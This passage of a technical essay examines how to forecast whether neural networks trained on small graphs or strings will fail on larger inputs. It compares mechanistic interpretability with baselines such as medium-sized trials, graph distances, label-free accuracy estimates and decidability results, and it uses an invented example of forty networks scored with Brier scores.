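An analysis may support only some of the four grades of forecast. The attention heads that Li and colleagues studied could support a forecast of the first grade by indicating which rule a network leans towards. A formula read from a circuit can support all four grades.

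### What the forecaster may see

The forecaster may see the weights, the training graphs and the network's activations on small graphs. For the third and fourth grades she also needs the large test graphs, but nobody may run the network on them until she commits to her forecast. Rival forecasters should have access to the same material.

The network's weights, the program that generates the test graphs, the score, and the threshold for failure all have to be fixed beforehand. The threshold can decide the result. On the largest random graphs in the benchmark by Minder and colleagues, for example, GIN got nearly all nodes right but almost no whole graph, so it could count as a success or a failure. The range of edge weights matters just as much for a network like the one that uses a distance cut-off to determine reachability. The forecaster should also write down in advance how her findings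 translate into probabilities, so that she can't adjust her confidence after seeing the answers.

### Forty invented networks

In an invented example, 40 networks are all perfect on small graphs, and 24 of them fail on large ones. A forecaster gives each network a probability of failing. The Brier score is the average squared difference between these probabilities and the outcomes, with failure counted as 1 and success as 0. Lower scores are better.

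Someone who knows only that 60 per cent of such networks fail can give every network a 0.6 probability of failing. The score is then (24 × 0.4² + 16 × 0.6²)/40 = 0.24.

A trial on medium-sized graphs takes little compute and does much better. It flags 25 networks, of which 22 later fail, and clears 15, of which 2 fail. Using those rates as probabilities, 0.88 for flagged networks and 0.13 for cleared ones, gives a score of about 0.11. Mechanistic analysis improves the forecast only if it brings the score below that.

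| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 60 per cent for every network | 0.240 |
| Medium-sized trial | 0.109 |
| Analysis giving 95 or 5 per cent, wrong about five networks | 0.115 |
| Analysis giving 95 or 5 per cent, wrong about four networks | 0.093 |
| Trial, plus an analysis that sorts the 15 cleared networks perfectly | 0.066 |

The trial also misjudges five networks, but an equally accurate analysis scores slightly worse because it assigns higher probabilities to its wrong forecasts. The last row shows that an analysis can be useful without replacing the trial. It only has to identify the two networks that passed the trial but will still fail, which are also the ones someone might mistakenly use.

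The trial's probabilities here come from the same 40 networks it is scored on, which makes its score look better than it should, so a real study should take them from other networks. Forty networks are also too few to distinguish close scores, because one more confident mistake would raise the analysis's score by 0.0225, which is more than its lead over the trial.

### A trial on slightly larger graphs

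Some failures appear as soon as inputs exceed the training size. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study of language models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters. After training on 15-digit addition, none of them could add 20-digit numbers, so a test just beyond the training length would have revealed the failure in every model.

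Other failures appear only on much larger graphs. In the benchmark by Minder and colleagues, the network that did best at finding a node's eccentricity would have passed a trial at 80 nodes, five times the training size, but it failed on every Delaunay graph with 800 nodes.

For strings, there is a theory of how long the trial must be. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, study transformers in which every number comes from a fixed finite list. They calculate a length C from the architecture and prove that if two such transformers agree on all strings up to length C, they agree on all strings. They represent the comparison as a machine that reads the string and can never return to a state it has left, so if any string leads the machine to a disagreement, some string no longer than C does too.

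A trial on random strings needs strings somewhat longer than C. For two symbols, C = 20 and an error of at most 1 per cent, the formula gives a length of 78. A network that stays within that error on random strings up to this length is wrong on fewer than 3 per cent of random strings up to any greater length. If the strings are all shorter than a threshold that depends on the task, a trial cannot distinguish some rival behaviours, however many strings it includes. For a language model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the length needed for this guarantee is far too large to test.

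Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that transformers in several simplified settings generalize when their internal behaviour on short inputs can simulate their behaviour on long ones. This suggests that an analyst could check whether larger inputs would require internal states that small inputs never produce.

These results don't carry over directly to graphs, which can change in more ways than length. In *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* (2026), a network did well on larger graphs from the same graphons as the training graphs (a graphon is a rule for edge probabilities that can generate graphs of any size). Its error rose sharply when the larger graphs came from altered graphons. The paper interprets this to mean that a change of graphon need not be hard at familiar sizes but becomes much harder when combined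 with a change of size. A medium-sized trial that changes only the number of nodes could miss such failures.

### The distance between training and test graphs

Another competing forecast measures how different the test graphs are from the training graphs, without using the network. Chuang and Jegelka's distance tracked the drop in accuracy on proteins of different sizes. They also tried it on molecules labelled by whether they cause cancer in male mice, female mice, male rats or female rats, training on each group in turn and testing on the other three. The correlation between distance and drop in accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.49 for an earlier graph distance, though four groups give only twelve pairs to compare.

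Their theory bounds the error on the test graphs by

error on the training graphs + 2 · K · W + λ,

where W is the distance between the two collections and K is the network's steepness. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single network of that kind can achieve on both collections. Nobody can calculate λ without correct answers for the test graphs, so in practice one has to assume that it is small.

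*Graph Representational Learning* (2025) gives related bounds for tasks with more than two classes, on the assumption that the probability of each class changes gradually with distance. Connectivity violates this assumption, because removing one edge from the middle of a row of 1,000 nodes splits the graph in two but leaves almost every node's local surroundings unchanged.

If all 40 invented networks trained on the same graphs, W is the same for each and can't be used to predict which ones will fail. A forecaster who relied on it would be back at 0.24. The steepness K varies between networks, and we can calculate a bound on it from the weights without understanding them. To show that understanding the weights helps, a forecast should therefore also beat one based on K.

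The distance can be slow to compute, too. On a collection of graphs averaging 284 nodes, Chuang and Jegelka needed about 32 seconds per pair. At that speed, comparing 100 training graphs with 100 test graphs would take about 89 hours, far longer than running a small network on the 100 test graphs. It is also unclear what such a distance should measure. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) lists as an open question which structural statistics control transfer between graph sizes, and notes that the explanation based on cycle lengths has not been established outside biology.

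### Architecture and training data alone

A forecaster can also work from the task and the type of network. Yang and colleagues describe a conjecture from 2024 that transformers generalize to longer inputs exactly when the task has a short program in RASP-L, a small programming language designed to match what transformers can compute. Later work proved a version of this for a related language, C-RASP, under an idealised training procedure. A forecaster could therefore make a prediction by looking for a program that solves the task, without examining any network. The proof guarantees success only once the training strings are long enough, and it doesn't give the required length.

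For graphs, the impossibility results of Wittig and colleagues and the capacity limit of Ye and colleagues support forecasts of the same kind. Such forecasts can be hard to beat. For the bracket networks of Li and colleagues, forecasts based only on training settings ranked the networks better than forecasts based on attention heads, as long as the held-out networks had familiar settings. But settings can't distinguish networks that differ only in their random seed, so a fair test of interpretability should include a group of such networks.

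### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

Several methods estimate a network's accuracy on new graphs whose correct answers are unknown. *GNNEvaluator* (2023) trains a second model to estimate how many nodes a graph network classifies correctly on an unseen graph, which may differ from the training graph in size, features and structure. *Online GNN Evaluation Under Test-time Graph Distribution Shifts* (2024) retrains a network on the new graphs and measures how much this training differs from the original. *Shapley-Guided Utility Learning for Effective Graph Inference Data Valuation* (2025) points out that such methods need separate training for every set of graphs, which becomes impractical when there are many sets.

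A signal that is easier to obtain is the size of the network's activations. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) reports that activations in graph networks shrink as test graphs become less like the training graphs. This may not hold for every kind of change. With sum aggregation, for example, activations would probably grow on graphs with higher degrees.

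The most recent results on estimating a network's accuracy are discouraging. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, tested a method that estimates accuracy from the network's confidence and from how often its predictions change when the input changes slightly. After a change in the node features of the amazon-ratings graph, the method estimated an accuracy of 0.81, but the true accuracy was 0.38. Correcting the network's confidence with this estimate increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.085 to 0.432. When Bahi used the true accuracy instead, a single correction factor reduced the gap to 0.024 or less on all five graphs. Bahi concludes that estimating accuracy without labels is the main unsolved problem. The experiments changed node features and edges, so they don't show how good the estimates are when only the graph's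 size changes.

Confidence is a poor predictor of correctness when a network consistently applies a wrong rule. The reachability network's confidence in its wrong answers should increase as the edges get heavier, and small changes to the input would not change those answers.

All of these label-free methods except the graph distances run the network on the new graphs first, so they can't produce an advance forecast. It is fairer to compare those that do with the counterfactual simulation of Huang and colleagues, which also runs the network first. For shortest paths, the label-free methods are little needed, since Bellman–Ford gives the correct answers.

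### What interpretability researchers ask for

As the rivals above show, training settings or a trial on larger inputs can predict some failures well. For these coarser forecasts, Sharkey and colleagues go too far when they call accurate prediction in new situations "arguably impossible" without understanding a model's internals. In the same review, they acknowledge that interpretability methods do not currently outperform methods that ignore the internals, and they ask researchers to compare the two. They add that an interpretability method needn't outperform the others if it adds something to them, as in the last row of the table of invented networks.

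Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretations could become a way to evaluate models if their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They use "predictive" in the scientific sense, meaning that a hypothesis about the mechanism implies what should happen under stated conditions. They want researchers to use a model's behaviour on familiar inputs to design tests it will probably fail.

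They also rate four families of methods, not including circuits, and none clearly meets all three standards. Probes get a "maybe" for prediction, and so do sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many candidate concepts. Attention patterns and networks with built-in concepts fail that standard. The rating for attention seems slightly harsh, because attention heads did carry some information about which rule the bracket networks would follow.

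An analysis would also be more useful if its findings applied to other networks. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what justifies applying a claim about one model to another. Two models' mechanisms can correspond in what they do, when they develop in training, where they are in the network, how they interact with other parts, and which region of weight space they occupy.

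Trott tested two of these on language models of four sizes, with nine random seeds each, by looking for attention heads that attend to the previous token. These heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps in all the models, but their positions varied much more than their timing.

Knowing what a mechanism does helps more in forecasting failures than knowing which neurons carry it out. The reachability shortcut that He and colleagues found worked the same way in every training run, whichever neurons it used. A forecaster could therefore expect a newly trained network to have a cut-off, but would have to read the cut-off's value from that network's weights.

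### Why not just run the large graphs?

An advance forecast has to beat testing the network on large graphs. For shortest paths that is hard to do, because a program can generate a thousand large graphs, solve them with Bellman–Ford and score a small network in far less time than a researcher needs to trace a circuit. The case for a forecast is stronger when correct answers take a lot of computation, as in hard optimisation problems, or when the large graphs don't exist yet.

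The usual reply is that no test covers every size. Yang and colleagues prove a strong version of this for transformers with two or more layers whose numerical precision grows with the length of the input. Such a transformer can check whether the counts of different letters in a string solve a given equation in whole numbers. It behaves exactly like a transformer that rejects every string until a string is long enough to contain a solution, and if the equation has no solution, the two always agree. For x² = 61y² + 1 with y at least 1, the smallest solution has x = 1,766,319,049, so tests on strings shorter than that would miss the difference.

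No general formula can give the length of the strings needed for the test. If one existed, a computer could decide whether any such equation has a solution by checking all strings up to that length, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do this. A formula exists if the transformer has fixed precision, but the required length can grow exponentially with the size of the program the transformer carries out.

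For graph networks, analysis has limits as well as testing. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) considers networks that use sum aggregation to classify whole graphs of any size. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether some graph makes it give a specified output. A general procedure for finding all failures would provide such an algorithm, so no such procedure can work on every network.

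They also prove that an algorithm does exist for networks that classify single nodes, if the degree has an upper limit. In a two-layer network with degrees of at most 3, a node's output depends on at most ten nodes, including itself. If node features come from a short list, a test on small graphs can cover every case that occurs in graphs of any size. The usual reply therefore fails here. With eight layers, the output can depend on up to 766 nodes, and there are far too many possible neighborhoods to test.

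An analysis can still largely settle the question for a particular network if it yields a formula that applies to graphs of any size, as it does for the ten-connection Bellman–Ford circuit. For a dense network without such a formula, like the one He and colleagues trained on seven tasks, running it on large graphs currently takes fewer resources than analysing it and is more informative.
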